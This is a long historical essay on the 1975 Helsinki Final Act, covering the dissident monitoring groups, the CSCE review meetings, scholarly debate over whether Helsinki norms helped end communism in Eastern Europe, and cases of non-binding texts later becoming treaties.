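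Dissidents elsewhere copied the Moscow group's model, founding Helsinki groups in Ukraine and Lithuania in November 1976, in Georgia in January 1977 and in Armenia that April. An offshoot of the Moscow group investigated the use of psychiatric hospitals to punish dissenters. In Czechoslovakia, a petition called Charter 77 appeared in January 1977. Its signatories, who included the playwright Václav Havel, asked their government to respect the rights it had accepted at Helsinki and in the UN covenants.

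Governments also monitored compliance. On 1 October 1975, NATO agreed that it could prepare a report on implementation before each meeting of its ministers. The first, *Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1975), was confidential and covered the period up to the end of November. The US Congress wanted more public monitoring, and in June 1976 it created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the US Helsinki Commission. Congresswoman Millicent Fenwick had pushed for it, and Congressman Dante Fascell became its chairman.

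Unusually, the Commission had members from both Congress and the executive branch. Oliver recalled that Kissinger argued this arrangement was unconstitutional and tried to stop the executive branch from appointing its share. When the commissioners planned a tour of Europe in November 1976, the Soviet Union refused them visas, and within three hours the rest of the Warsaw Pact had done the same. The commissioners went to western capitals instead. Back in Washington, the Commission held hearings, issued statements and translated the monitors' reports for other governments. One of its senior staff had been a Moscow correspondent and knew the monitors personally.

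### How a complaint reached Belgrade

Orlov had thought about this route from the start. *Goals of Helsinki Groups*, a KGB memorandum of 15 November 1976, treats the monitors as part of a western effort to create the appearance of an internal opposition. Andropov also reported that Orlov had urged Richard Combs, a diplomat at the US embassy, to get Washington to recognise the group officially and use its information in talks between governments, including at Belgrade. Andropov was describing, from the target's side, the boomerang pattern that Keck and Sikkink set out in their book 22 years later.

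The Belgrade meeting opened on 4 October 1977. At first, no western delegate would name a person or a country. Speakers instead referred to a country "north of here and east of there" where certain events seemed not to conform to certain provisions. Reporters told Oliver that they could not write stories about an unnamed country and that editors would not print them.

Charter 77 is an example of this change. Its signatories had written that Czechoslovakia was violating freedom of expression, among other rights, and their government treated the petition itself as an offence. By Oliver's account, the government cracked down on signatories the day before the meeting opened, and the American delegation pressed the issue of free speech partly for that reason. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice who led the delegation, then named Charter 77 and Czechoslovakia at the meeting. His staff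 gave reporters copies of the American statements and briefed them after each session, and newspapers soon reported the confrontation. The Czechoslovak delegation had to hear, in front of 34 others, a complaint that citizens could not safely make in Prague.

NATO allies were appalled and feared that the Soviet delegation would walk out. Their governments sent formal protests to Washington, and their ambassadors came one at a time to complain to Goldberg. Oliver had told Goldberg that the Soviets could not leave, because Moscow had promoted the Final Act as a great achievement of Brezhnev's. The Soviet delegation stayed but kept trying to move from reviewing old promises to discussing new proposals. Over five months, the Americans named every Warsaw Pact country and six individuals.

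The Belgrade meeting closed on 9 March 1978 with no substantial new commitments, only an agreement to meet again in Madrid. Albert Sherer, the career diplomat whom Goldberg had displaced, called it a failure. Oliver called it a triumph, because the Americans had wanted a thorough review and another meeting, and had got both. Oliver was hardly neutral, having taken part in the quarrel, and he was speaking decades later. But whether Belgrade failed depends on what review meetings are for. Diplomats who judged it by its text were right that it produced very little, but the monitors thought it worthwhile even without a text, because foreign governments would repeat the monitors' complaints aloud there.

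The Belgrade meeting also led to a private monitor in the West, Helsinki Watch, which activists founded in New York in 1978 with Goldberg's help. For the Madrid meeting, it prepared reports on abuses in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, as well as in the United States. In 1982 it joined committees from seven other western countries in an international federation, and in 1988 it became Human Rights Watch.

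### What monitoring cost

The KGB at first watched the Moscow group without taking harsh measures, but this changed around the turn of 1977. In *Stopping Helsinki Groups*, a memorandum of 5 January, Andropov (1977) told the leadership about the KGB's measures against the groups. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the KGB argued that the group's reports were undermining Soviet claims to be carrying out the Final Act, and that the group could do serious damage to Soviet interests. Later that month Andropov proposed to end the activities of Orlov, Alexander Ginzburg and others "once and for all". The first arrests followed within weeks.

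The state held Orlov throughout the Belgrade meeting and did not try him until ten weeks after it closed. As late as 1 April 1978, the KGB and the chief prosecutor were writing to the party's Central Committee about delaying the trials of Orlov, Ginzburg, Anatoly Shcharansky and the Georgian monitor Zviad Gamsakhurdia, according to a listing in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (1977). The timing suggests that Soviet leaders did not want a prominent trial while the other signatories were discussing the Soviet record in Belgrade. If so, the review meeting delayed the monitors' punishment but did not prevent it.

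The court convicted Orlov of "anti-Soviet agitation". The evidence was his protest letters about human rights abuses, which the court called slander. The table lists the sentences of ten members of the Moscow group but omits others who were convicted, including Ginzburg.

| Member | Date of sentence | Prison or labour camp | Internal exile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuri Orlov | May 1978 | 7 years | 5 years |
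| Vladimir Slepak | June 1978 | none | 5 years |
| Anatoly Shcharansky | July 1978 | 13 years | none |
| Malva Landa | March 1980 | none | 5 years |
| Viktor Nekipelov | June 1980 | 7 years | 5 years |
| Leonard Ternovsky | December 1980 | 3 years | none |
| Tatiana Osipova | April 1981 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Feliks Serebrov | July 1981 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Anatoly Marchenko | September 1981 | 10 years | 5 years |
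| Ivan Kovalev | April 1982 | 5 years | 5 years |

These ten people received a total of 54 years of prison and camp and 40 years of internal exile. Five of the sentences came after the Madrid review meeting opened in November 1980, when foreign attention should have offered some protection.

The state got rid of other members by allowing or forcing them to leave the country. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a founding member, emigrated in February 1977, and three other founders also left. Petro Grigorenko, a former general, went abroad for medical treatment and lost his citizenship while he was there. By the end of 1981 only three members remained at liberty in the Soviet Union: Elena Bonner, Naum Meiman and the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova. The authorities then opened a case against Kalistratova, who was 75. In September 1982 Bonner announced that the group was ending its work.

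The CIA concluded in a 1985 assessment, since published by the National Security Archive, that "open human rights activity and nationalist dissent have been effectively repressed". An observer that year would have had good grounds for calling the Helsinki monitors a failure.

### Madrid and the trade between baskets

The Madrid review meeting was in recess when the Moscow group dissolved. It had begun in November 1980, and by December 1981 the diplomats had only three paragraphs of the final document left to agree on. Then Poland's government imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. The western delegations refused to negotiate as if nothing had happened, but they didn't want to end the meeting.

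Western foreign ministers came to the Madrid review meeting early in 1982 to condemn martial law in Poland. The Polish delegate, who was chairing, closed the session at one o'clock with half of them still waiting to speak. The Americans retaliated. A session could not end until everyone agreed on the date of the next one, so Oliver, an American delegate, withheld agreement. The delegates sat through lunch and into the evening while journalists waited outside. The Soviet side eventually accepted a break of eight months, until November 1982.

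The consensus rule thus let a single government block condemnation or keep its opponents at the meeting. Neither manoeuvre helped Solidarity's imprisoned members, though the meeting survived a crisis in which either bloc might have abandoned it.

The final document of September 1983 gave Moscow the conference on European military security it had long wanted, which opened in Stockholm in January 1984. In return, the West got expert meetings in Ottawa on human rights and in Bern on contacts between people, a cultural forum in Budapest, and another full review meeting in Vienna in 1986. Oliver thought the human rights language a marginal improvement on Helsinki's. He gave part of the credit to Andropov's son Igor, a Soviet delegate he had befriended, but that is hard to verify. The bargain between security and human rights is better documented, and it is a clear case of linkage, because Soviet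 diplomats kept attending human rights reviews in a process that also gave them security talks.

### The releases and the Vienna document

Bargains between the superpowers freed the first prominent monitors. In February 1986 the Soviet Union released Shcharansky in a prisoner exchange in Berlin. In October it released Orlov from Siberian exile and sent him to the United States. The National Security Archive attributes Orlov's release to a deal that settled a spy scandal and cleared the way for the Reykjavik summit between Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Americans probably asked for Orlov because he was famous as a Helsinki monitor, but Gorbachev's agreement had more to do with what he wanted from Reagan.

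The Vienna meeting opened the following month. On 8 December Anatoly Marchenko died in prison after a long hunger strike for the release of all Soviet political prisoners. Later that month Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow from the closed city of Gorky, and early in 1987 the government pardoned more than a hundred political prisoners. Orlov's conviction stood until 1990, when the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled it. The judges found that he had criticised state agencies for breaking specific points of international agreements on human rights, and that such criticism was not a crime.

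Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, surprised the delegates in Vienna by proposing a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments withheld their consent for two years while they pressed for more prisoner releases and easier emigration. The proposal reversed the old bargain, because the Soviet government now wanted a human rights meeting and had to make human rights concessions to get it. The talks also covered other subjects, including military questions, culture and the environment (Hechenblaikner and Brait, *Freedom and Security*).

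The concluding document of January 1989 was more exact than the Final Act, though still not binding. In 1975 the signatories had promised to look favourably on applications to travel. They now accepted everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, and to return. They also agreed to answer one another's questions about human rights cases, and to meet to discuss a case if asked. If that failed, the complaining government could raise the case with all the others without waiting for a review meeting. Conferences on human rights followed in Paris, Copenhagen and Moscow.

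The signatories also promised to respect the right of individuals to observe and promote the implementation of CSCE commitments and to associate with others for that purpose, activities for which Orlov had spent seven years in a labour camp.

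## Testing whether Helsinki caused change in the Soviet bloc

Within a year of the Vienna document of January 1989, communist rule had collapsed or was collapsing in all six of Moscow's Warsaw Pact allies. The Final Act may have helped cause this, but events could have followed the same order if economic decline or a new Soviet leader had caused the collapse and the Final Act had contributed nothing.

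### Thomas's argument

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe and to the largely peaceful way it ended. He does not claim that they were the only cause. *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), his earlier chapter in Risse, Ropp and Sikkink's book on the spiral model, also rejects single-cause accounts of 1989 and accepts that the effect was stronger in some countries than in others.

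Thomas builds the argument in stages: emergence, framing, mobilisation, backlash and socialisation. In outline:

1. Western governments got human rights into the Final Act, which made them a legitimate subject of talks between East and West.
2. Activists and sympathetic politicians presented the Final Act as a human rights agreement above all, although Soviet leaders had presented it as a settlement of Europe's borders.
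3. Opposition groups that disagreed about much else organised around its promises, and western campaigners gained a reason to work with them.
4. Communist governments cracked down, which gave the campaigners more violations to publicise.
5. Reform-minded communists came to accept the norms, or at least to want the approval of governments that held them, and one-party rule became harder to defend.

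To show that these steps happened, Thomas used process tracing, which means searching documents and testimony for evidence of each link in a chain of decisions. He interviewed dozens of officials and activists from the United States, Western Europe, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union.

Thomas's argument implies that if the 35 governments had signed a text on borders and trade, without Principle VII or the third basket, communist governments would have faced weaker opposition, western diplomats would have had less standing to name prisoners, and one-party rule would have lasted longer or ended with more bloodshed. This can't be tested directly, but historians can check whether people in the Soviet bloc were already organising around human rights before they could cite the Final Act.

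Other historians have studied individual steps in the causal chain. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) draws on archives in eight countries, and Pap (2025), in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, calls it the most comprehensive diplomatic history of the negotiations. Morgan sees the conference as an attempt by governments in both blocs to strengthen their legitimacy. This motive helps explain why Soviet leaders could not simply disown the text when it became inconvenient.

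Yuliya von Saal (2014), in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, used unpublished Moscow records, memoirs and interviews to argue that the Kremlin felt sure of its success in 1975 and underestimated the human rights provisions. The Politburo had nevertheless hesitated, according to Péter Bencsik in Betekintő's *CSCE, Helsinki* (2025), until the diplomat Anatoly Kovalev, with Andropov's support, persuaded it to make the concessions on paper only. Von Saal dates the domestic consequences to 1986 and after, when a liberalisation that had begun under the leadership's control developed its own momentum. If that dating is right, the norms had a strong effect inside the Soviet Union only after its leader had given people the freedom to invoke them.

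Sarah Snyder's work covers the years before that, when repression after the Belgrade meeting left the eastern monitoring groups with poor prospects. According to Snyder (2009), in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War*, western activists then stepped in. The Wilson Center's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* summarises the thesis of her later book, which is that a transnational network made human rights a central element of East-West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. However, the network had to work through western governments. Andrei Zagorski, in the essay collection that Pap reviews, points out that even the complaints procedure agreed in Vienna never let individuals or organisations file a complaint themselves.

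### Human rights in the bloc before 1975

Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, object to accounts that treat human rights as a western idea that entered the socialist states through the Final Act. By the 1960s those states had their own doctrine, which held that socialism gave people fuller rights than capitalism did, including political freedoms. Their diplomats campaigned at the United Nations for self-determination and against racial discrimination. Most of these states ratified the UN's two human rights covenants before Britain did in 1976.

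Some citizens took the doctrine more seriously than its creators intended. Soviet dissidents began to invoke human rights in the late 1960s. In Poland, after the government crushed student protests in 1968, left-wing Catholics and disillusioned reform communists found common ground in the idea of human dignity. Their contacts later contributed to the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR), an opposition group. In Bulgaria, the Communist Party promised workers more social rights in return for higher productivity, and workers used the promise against the state when it failed to deliver those rights.

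Opponents of communist rule also did not always invoke the Final Act after it became available to them. When KOR's intellectuals tried to win over Polish workers in 1976, they avoided the language of human rights and talked about everyday workplace problems.

This evidence is consistent with the claim that the Final Act gave existing dissenters a better tool, but it weighs heavily against the broader claim that Helsinki brought human rights to the Soviet bloc. Unlike the Soviet dissidents of the 1960s, those active after the Final Act had scheduled meetings at which foreign governments would repeat their complaints, and they built matching groups across five Soviet republics.

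The home-grown tradition was in place by the 1960s, so it also cannot explain by itself why change came twenty years later. It probably mattered most inside the ruling parties. In the 1980s Eastern Bloc governments planned a socialist declaration of human rights as propaganda, but reformers who equated human rights with democratisation used the project to advance their cause.

### The defeat of 1982

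Timing is a bigger problem for the Helsinki effect itself. Pap reports that Douglas Selvage, using the files of the Warsaw Pact's security services, found that these services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. In Poland this took martial law, because Solidarity had at one point had ten million members. Most members of the opposition were in a worse position in 1982 than in 1977, the opposite of what we would expect if the Final Act had steadily strengthened them.

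In Bencsik's summary, Robert Brier concludes that the Helsinki process did not create the dissident movements and that they played an almost negligible part in the fall of communism. Western politicians placed little hope in the dissidents, and some thought that supporting them would do harm.

Thomas can account for the crackdown, which is the fourth step of the argument. But a theory that predicts both the rise of the monitors and their defeat needs other supporting evidence, and the best candidate is what happened abroad. Selvage found that the security services could not destroy the transnational network, because its western members were out of their reach and kept lobbying. This explains how the issue survived after the Moscow group dissolved, but not why communist governments began to give way after defeating the monitors.

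### Economic decline

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the collection that Pap reviews, Badalassi and Snyder observe that historians now regularly mention the CSCE alongside older explanations for the end of the Cold War, such as Reagan's arms build-up, Gorbachev's reforms and the bloc's economic troubles. Mentioning them together does not show how much each mattered.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the end of the Cold War largely as the Soviet Union's response to its economic decline relative to the United States. They stress the costs of empire, including the cheap energy that Moscow supplied to its allies. On this view, Soviet leaders retreated because they could no longer afford to maintain the empire, and the human rights text of the Helsinki Final Act had little to do with their decision.

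*Explaining the Cold War's end* (Evangelista 2014) applies two standard tests to the economic decline explanation. A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is to remain viable, while a "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would go a long way towards proving it. Economic decline easily passes the hoop test, because there is plenty of evidence that Soviet leaders worried about the economy. But they had always worried about it, and under both Khrushchev and Brezhnev officials tried to reform economic management without giving up Eastern Europe. When workforce growth slowed in the 1950s, Khrushchev made deep cuts in the army, but he combined them with more nuclear missiles and threats over Berlin.

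Evangelista finds no conclusive evidence for a version of the argument popular in the late 1980s, that the Soviet military itself wanted a "breathing space", a few years of restraint in which to modernise. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov lost his job after insisting on immediate increases in weapons spending, although some western analysts considered him the main advocate of a breathing space.

Brooks and Wohlforth reply that they never set out to explain each individual decision. They add that the economy could still have mattered even though hardly anyone foresaw the Soviet collapse, just as an asteroid can do damage even if astronomers miss it. The comparison is only partly fair because economic decline, unlike an asteroid, changes foreign policy only through leaders who notice it and decide how to respond.

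### Gorbachev's choices and the party elites

Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and most of the political change in the bloc came after that. In July 1986 he told the Politburo that the methods the Soviet Union had used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, where it had sent in tanks, would no longer work. That November he warned Eastern European leaders not to count on Soviet troops to keep them in power.

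Evangelista reconstructs how this became public policy. In April 1988 the Soviet Foreign Ministry asked a Moscow research institute for proposals to cut conventional forces, and the Defence Ministry declined to take part. In July Gorbachev told the General Staff to plan large reductions. On 9 November the defence council, which he chaired, ordered a plan for withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe. Gorbachev presented the initiative to the rest of the leadership more or less at the last minute. On 7 December he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and that "freedom of choice" applied to socialist countries too.

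Some of the ideas in that speech came from Gorbachev's advisers, who had picked them up from Eastern European and other foreign socialists in the 1950s and 1960s. The military proposals owed much to western peace researchers and to an international commission on disarmament led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. So a transnational network did influence the decision that mattered most for Eastern Europe, but its members were arms control specialists, and the Helsinki monitors do not appear in this chain of events.

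The CSCE does appear, through its security talks. In September 1986 Gorbachev used the alarm over the Chernobyl nuclear accident to push through an agreement on military inspections at the Stockholm conference, which the Madrid review meeting had set up. Oliver Bange, another contributor to the collection that Pap reviews, argues that Soviet leaders under Gorbachev traded human rights concessions for what they wanted in such military talks. The Stasi, East Germany's security police, saw this as a sell-out.

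To separate Gorbachev's influence from the economy's, Evangelista imagines a Soviet Union with high oil prices or successful reforms. Gorbachev would then have been in less of a hurry to shed the cost of his allies, but Evangelista still finds it hard to picture him sending in the army. The reverse case, a different leader facing the same economic problems, is at least as informative. The Soviet Union still had 380,000 troops in East Germany during the talks on German unification, enough for such a leader to have obstructed any settlement. Both thought experiments depend on a judgement of Gorbachev's character that nobody can verify, though his private remarks support it. In March 1989 he told his ambassadors to the socialist countries that "bloody methods" were excluded.

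Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution from Jan Gross, argues that outside Poland the organised opposition was tiny, and that communist establishments of party officials, managers and policemen brought themselves down. They had borrowed from the West to pay for a standard of living they could not sustain, and they no longer believed in their own system. In 1989 their authority collapsed as a bank does in a run. This explanation fits the speed of events that autumn better than any account based on fifteen years of monitoring. But elites had been cynical long before 1989, and the change was that Moscow would no longer rescue them.

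### The same text in different countries

Seven of the eight communist governments in the table, all but Albania's, signed the same text on the same day, so the text alone cannot explain why those seven fared differently from one another.

| Country | Position towards western credit | Opposition before 1989 | How communist rule ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | Heavy debt | Solidarity, a mass movement | Talks, then elections in June 1989 |
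| Hungary | Heavy debt | Small, with reformers inside the party | Talks in 1989 |
| East Germany | Close to insolvency in the early 1980s | Small and partly based in the churches | Mass flight and protest in autumn 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia | Little debt | Charter 77 | Mass protest in November 1989 |
| Bulgaria | Debt that grew in the late 1980s | Small groups, formed late | Party colleagues removed the leader in November 1989 |
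| Romania | Paid off its debt in the 1980s | Very little | Violent uprising in December 1989 |
| Soviet Union | Wanted western trade and arms control | Helsinki groups, crushed by 1982 | Reform from above, then dissolution in 1991 |
| Albania (did not sign) | Isolated | No organised groups | Protests from 1990, election defeat in 1992 |

Albania, the one country whose government declined to sign at Helsinki, is the nearest thing to a control case. Communist rule ended there too, so a government could fall without having signed. But Albania is a poor control because it was unusual to begin with. According to research by Mëhill Kaba in the collection that Pap reviews, its leaders stayed out partly because they recognised that their hold on the country required isolation. By the time Albanians protested, they had also watched every neighbouring regime in the bloc give way.

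Communist rule ended throughout the region within about three years, whether or not a country had dissidents, was in debt or had signed the Helsinki Final Act, so the collapse probably had a shared cause. Moscow's refusal to use force is the obvious candidate, even for Albania, which had left the Soviet camp long before but whose leaders could not ignore what happened in Romania.

The Final Act may have had more influence on what followed the collapse than on the collapse itself. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, well-known people were ready to negotiate and take office. Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, recalls that Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77, became president within days of demonstrators carrying signs demanding it, and that the upheavals were almost all peaceful except in Romania, where the opposition was weakest. That would fit Thomas's claim about peaceful change, but the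 pattern is loose, because Bulgaria and East Germany also had weak oppositions and avoided a bloodbath.

### Debt and linkage

Bencsik suggests that debt to the West might explain the differences before 1989. On this view, governments without such debt found it relatively easy to suppress the protest groups that formed after Helsinki, because they did not need to please western lenders. Bencsik draws this view from work by Selvage, Brier and others rather than from new data.

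Selvage gives the most specific account, in which the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland repressed their dissidents successfully until 1982. From then on, the socialist economies were so weak that they risked bankruptcy without western loans and trade, and the Helsinki effect began. To escape it, a government had to become self-sufficient and return to Stalinist controls, which only Romania tried.

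The clearest example is the loan of a billion marks to East Germany that the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss secretly negotiated in 1983. No contract tied the money to human rights, and West Germany paid in advance. Yet East Germany removed the automatic shooting devices along its border with West Germany by November 1984, its border guards harassed western visitors less, and the two governments signed a new postal agreement. East Germany refused to lower the age at which its citizens could travel west. When some East Germans took refuge in western embassies early in 1984, the government allowed a further 40,000 people to emigrate.

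Gorbachev cannot have caused these concessions, because they began before he took office. The East German dissidents are unlikely to have caused them either, because the dissidents were few and weak. Credit is a more plausible cause. It also fits the contrast with Romania and Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia owed little and kept a border regime almost as harsh as Romania's.

Poland was deeply in debt to western lenders when its government imposed martial law in December 1981, so dependence on them did not prevent the largest crackdown of the period. At most, debt made repression more expensive to keep up.

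Much of the evidence suggests that linkage caused the changes Thomas attributes to the norm. Bencsik notes that the dissidents campaigned mainly on Principle VII, the general promise of human rights, while the concessions won by western economic pressure almost all concerned the third basket, especially travel and emigration. If the dissidents' use of the norm had been the main cause, one would expect more progress on free speech and association. West Germany had also been trading economic favours for human contacts since Willy Brandt's chancellorship, which began six years before the Final Act.

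Some of the concessions helped the governments that made them. East Germany used emigration to relieve domestic discontent. Officials usually refused a first application and often punished the applicant, but people who kept applying and joined opposition activities became more likely to be allowed to leave. The state thus removed its most determined critics while keeping skilled specialists. Counting exit permits would have shown progress on the third basket while the opposition was losing members.

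But western governments might have used their leverage as creditors to get better terms of trade instead. The Final Act gave them humanitarian requests that the Soviet bloc had already accepted, and the monitors supplied names to attach to them. The bargains that freed Shcharansky and Orlov in 1986 probably followed this pattern. The norm and the people who had made it famous therefore explain some of what the West asked for, though linkage explains the pressure.

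The historian Csaba Békés thinks scholars have overrated the third basket, and that the second, on economic cooperation, did more to bring the regimes down because it led to dependence and debt. That would make the Final Act important for a reason that has little to do with human rights. But he probably gives the document too much credit, since Poland had begun to borrow heavily from western banks several years before 1975. Bencsik thinks neither basket would have been enough without the other, or without the Soviet Union's overspending.

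Hungary shows how hard it is to prove a link in a single case. In 1987 its government decided to make travel to the West easier, which led to a passport valid for every country without an exit visa. That year it also received a billion-mark loan from West Germany. Bencsik found no evidence that one led to the other. Austria had been pressing Hungary to open the border since before the Final Act, and Hungary had cleared the mines from it by 1971.

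### What process tracing can establish

Process tracing supports the early steps of Thomas's argument well. Activists quoted the Final Act in their reports, the KGB told the Soviet leadership that this was doing damage, and western diplomats repeated the activists' complaints at review meetings. If any of this evidence had been missing, the argument would have failed its hoop test.

The evidence for the last step is much weaker. A smoking gun would be a record of Soviet leaders deciding to free prisoners or open borders because they felt bound by what they had signed, rather than because they wanted a loan or a summit. The better-documented releases look like bargains. The difficulty is equifinality, where different causes can lead to the same result. A reformer who believed in human rights and a cynic who needed credit would both have let Orlov go. Evangelista traces a single speech through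 minutes, memoirs and interviews, and still does not choose one theory over the others.

The conclusion also depends on where the tracing starts, because a historian who begins in 1975 will see the Final Act set events in motion, while one who begins in 1968 will see an existing movement take it up. Interviews can mislead too, since people who took part in a victory tend to remember their part as important. Evangelista criticises another scholar for inferring the views of the whole Soviet officer corps from the recollections of nine former officers. Thomas interviewed many more people and also had documents, but officials and activists who had spent years on Helsinki were unlikely to tell him that it had made no difference.

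No amount of tracing can say how long communist rule would have lasted without Principle VII. What the Helsinki case does support is a set of conditions under which a non-binding promise can cause trouble for a government that never meant to keep it, some on firmer evidence than others:

- The government had published the promise, and parts of it were specific enough for an ordinary person to see that officials had broken it. The monitors' reports leave little doubt that this mattered.
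- Some of the monitors were beyond the government's reach. The eastern groups were nearly all gone by 1982, and without the western half of the network there would have been few people left to press their cases.
- The government needed something from those who cared about the promise, and they were willing to use that need. The East German loan and the bargaining in Vienna are good evidence for this, with Poland in 1981 as a warning that it can fail.
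- The people in charge were unwilling to go on using force. This condition probably mattered most in 1989, and it is the one that owes least to the Final Act.

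## Case histories of non-binding texts that led to treaties

More than fifty years after its signing, the Final Act is still a political document without legal force, and so are nearly all the texts its review meetings produced. A few related agreements did become binding, but the clearer examples of non-binding texts becoming law come from other fields.

### What became law after Helsinki

In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. Diplomats had agreed on the mandate for the talks in Vienna while the CSCE review meeting was under way there, so the treaty owed its negotiating forum partly to Helsinki. Its content came from elsewhere, because the Final Act had no weapons limits to make binding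 and only asked governments to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead.

That request became more demanding in 1986, when the Stockholm conference lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period and let governments demand inspections that the host could not refuse. Later agreements added yearly exchanges of data on armed forces. All these rules are still only politically binding. On Abbott and Snidal's sliding scale, they became more precise and easier to verify without moving closer to legal obligation.

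The clearest case of a CSCE promise becoming law concerns national minorities. The Final Act dealt with them in a single sentence of Principle VII, and the CSCE's Copenhagen Document of June 1990 covered them in much more detail. In February 1995 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on the subject for signature. According to the treaty's official commentary, the *Explanatory Report to the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (1995), heads of government meeting in Vienna in October 1993 had called for the CSCE's political commitments to be turned into legal obligations as far as possible, and the drafters used the Copenhagen Document as a guide. The treaty's article on religious freedom, for example, combines parts of three paragraphs from that document.

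The idea of a binding rule was much older than the Copenhagen Document, so the order of events does not prove that the non-binding text caused the treaty. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had proposed a binding rule in 1961, but government experts concluded in 1973 that there was no special legal need for it, and the matter rested until 1990. By 1993 Yugoslavia had broken up in a war between its peoples, and governments had come to see the treatment of minorities as a question of peace. The war better explains why governments wanted a treaty, while the Copenhagen Document probably explains some of the treaty's wording and why the drafting committee needed less than a year.

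They also limited what it required of states. The convention does not define "national minority", because the drafters could not agree on a definition, and most of its articles set goals that states may pursue in their own way. The campaigning organisation Minority Rights Group found a clearly expressed right in only one article, which lets people choose whether to be treated as members of a minority. Elsewhere it found qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and "as far as possible". The convention is legally binding, but its content is not much stricter than the Copenhagen commitments. It has been in force since 1998, and Council of Europe records show 39 ratifications.

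Legal force did not preserve these agreements once Russia turned against them, and it made Russia's neighbours little safer. Russia suspended its part in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023. In October 2023 it passed a law to leave the minorities convention. Activists had revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, but a Moscow court dissolved it in January 2023, partly because it had worked outside its home region. Russia did not leave the OSCE, although its invasion of Ukraine violated the non-binding Final Act's principle on frontiers.

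### Five texts and their treaties

In each of the cases in the table, an international body adopted a non-binding text and a treaty on the same subject followed.

| Subject | Non-binding text | Treaty | Years between | Main sponsor | What set off the treaty | Cost of complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer space | UN declaration, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 3 | The United States and the Soviet Union | The approach of moon landings | Low, since neither sponsor planned to do what it banned |
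| Human rights | Universal Declaration, 1948 | Two UN covenants, 1966 | 18 | UN bodies, later joined by newly independent states | A plan made in 1947, revived by decolonisation | High on paper, but enforcement was weak |
| Nuclear accidents | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Two conventions, 1986 | About 2 | Governments with nuclear industries | The Chernobyl accident | Low, mostly sharing information |
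| Hazardous chemicals | Voluntary consent procedure, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 9 | UN agencies and importing countries | The Rio summit of 1992 | Modest: paperwork and some lost sales |
| Foreign bribery | OECD recommendation, 1994 | Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 | 3 | The United States | American pressure | High for exporters that relied on bribes |

### Outer space

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted nine principles for the use of space. No country could claim the moon, for example, and governments would be responsible for what their companies did in orbit. The Soviet Union had wanted a treaty, but the United States preferred a resolution. Two months earlier the Assembly had called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after both superpowers had said they did not intend to.

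By the middle of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had both landed probes on the moon, and each had reason to worry that the other would get people there first. President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty in May. On 16 June the two governments submitted drafts. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope. The Soviet Union had wanted any country that let one state track spacecraft from its territory to give others the same right, but it settled for a promise to consider such requests equally. The two governments had a text by December and opened it for signature in January 1967.

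Most of the 1963 principles reappear in the treaty almost word for word, which helps explain how negotiators finished in six months. Moscow had asked for a treaty before the declaration, so the declaration cannot have created Soviet interest in one. American interest grew as the moon landings came closer. A treaty would therefore probably have come without the declaration. The declaration's main contribution may have been its timing, because governments agreed that nobody could own the moon before any of them could try to claim it.

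The treaty was also easy to obey. A nuclear weapon in orbit is harder to control and less accurate than a missile on the ground, so the military had little use for one. The Soviet Union went on testing a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a circuit, and American officials accepted that these tests did not break the treaty.

### Human rights

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The declaration is a weaker example of soft law becoming binding than it looks, though defenders of soft law cite it most readily. The UN Commission on Human Rights had decided in December 1947 to prepare a declaration and a treaty together, before governments could see whether the declaration worked. The declaration was finished first, largely because it was not binding.

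Converting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaties took 18 years. Western governments were willing to make a right to free speech legally binding at once, but not a right to housing, so in 1952 the UN General Assembly decided to write two separate covenants. The next year the United States announced that it would join neither, because many senators feared that human rights treaties would override American law, including racial segregation laws. The Commission on Human Rights sent its drafts to the Assembly in 1954, and a committee then argued over the articles for 12 years.

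During those twelve years the UN's membership doubled, mainly because colonies became independent. The new members wanted binding rules on self-determination and racial discrimination. Both covenants open with a right of peoples to self-determination, which is not in the declaration, and both omit the declaration's right to own property. A different majority therefore rewrote parts of the declaration's text while turning it into binding law.

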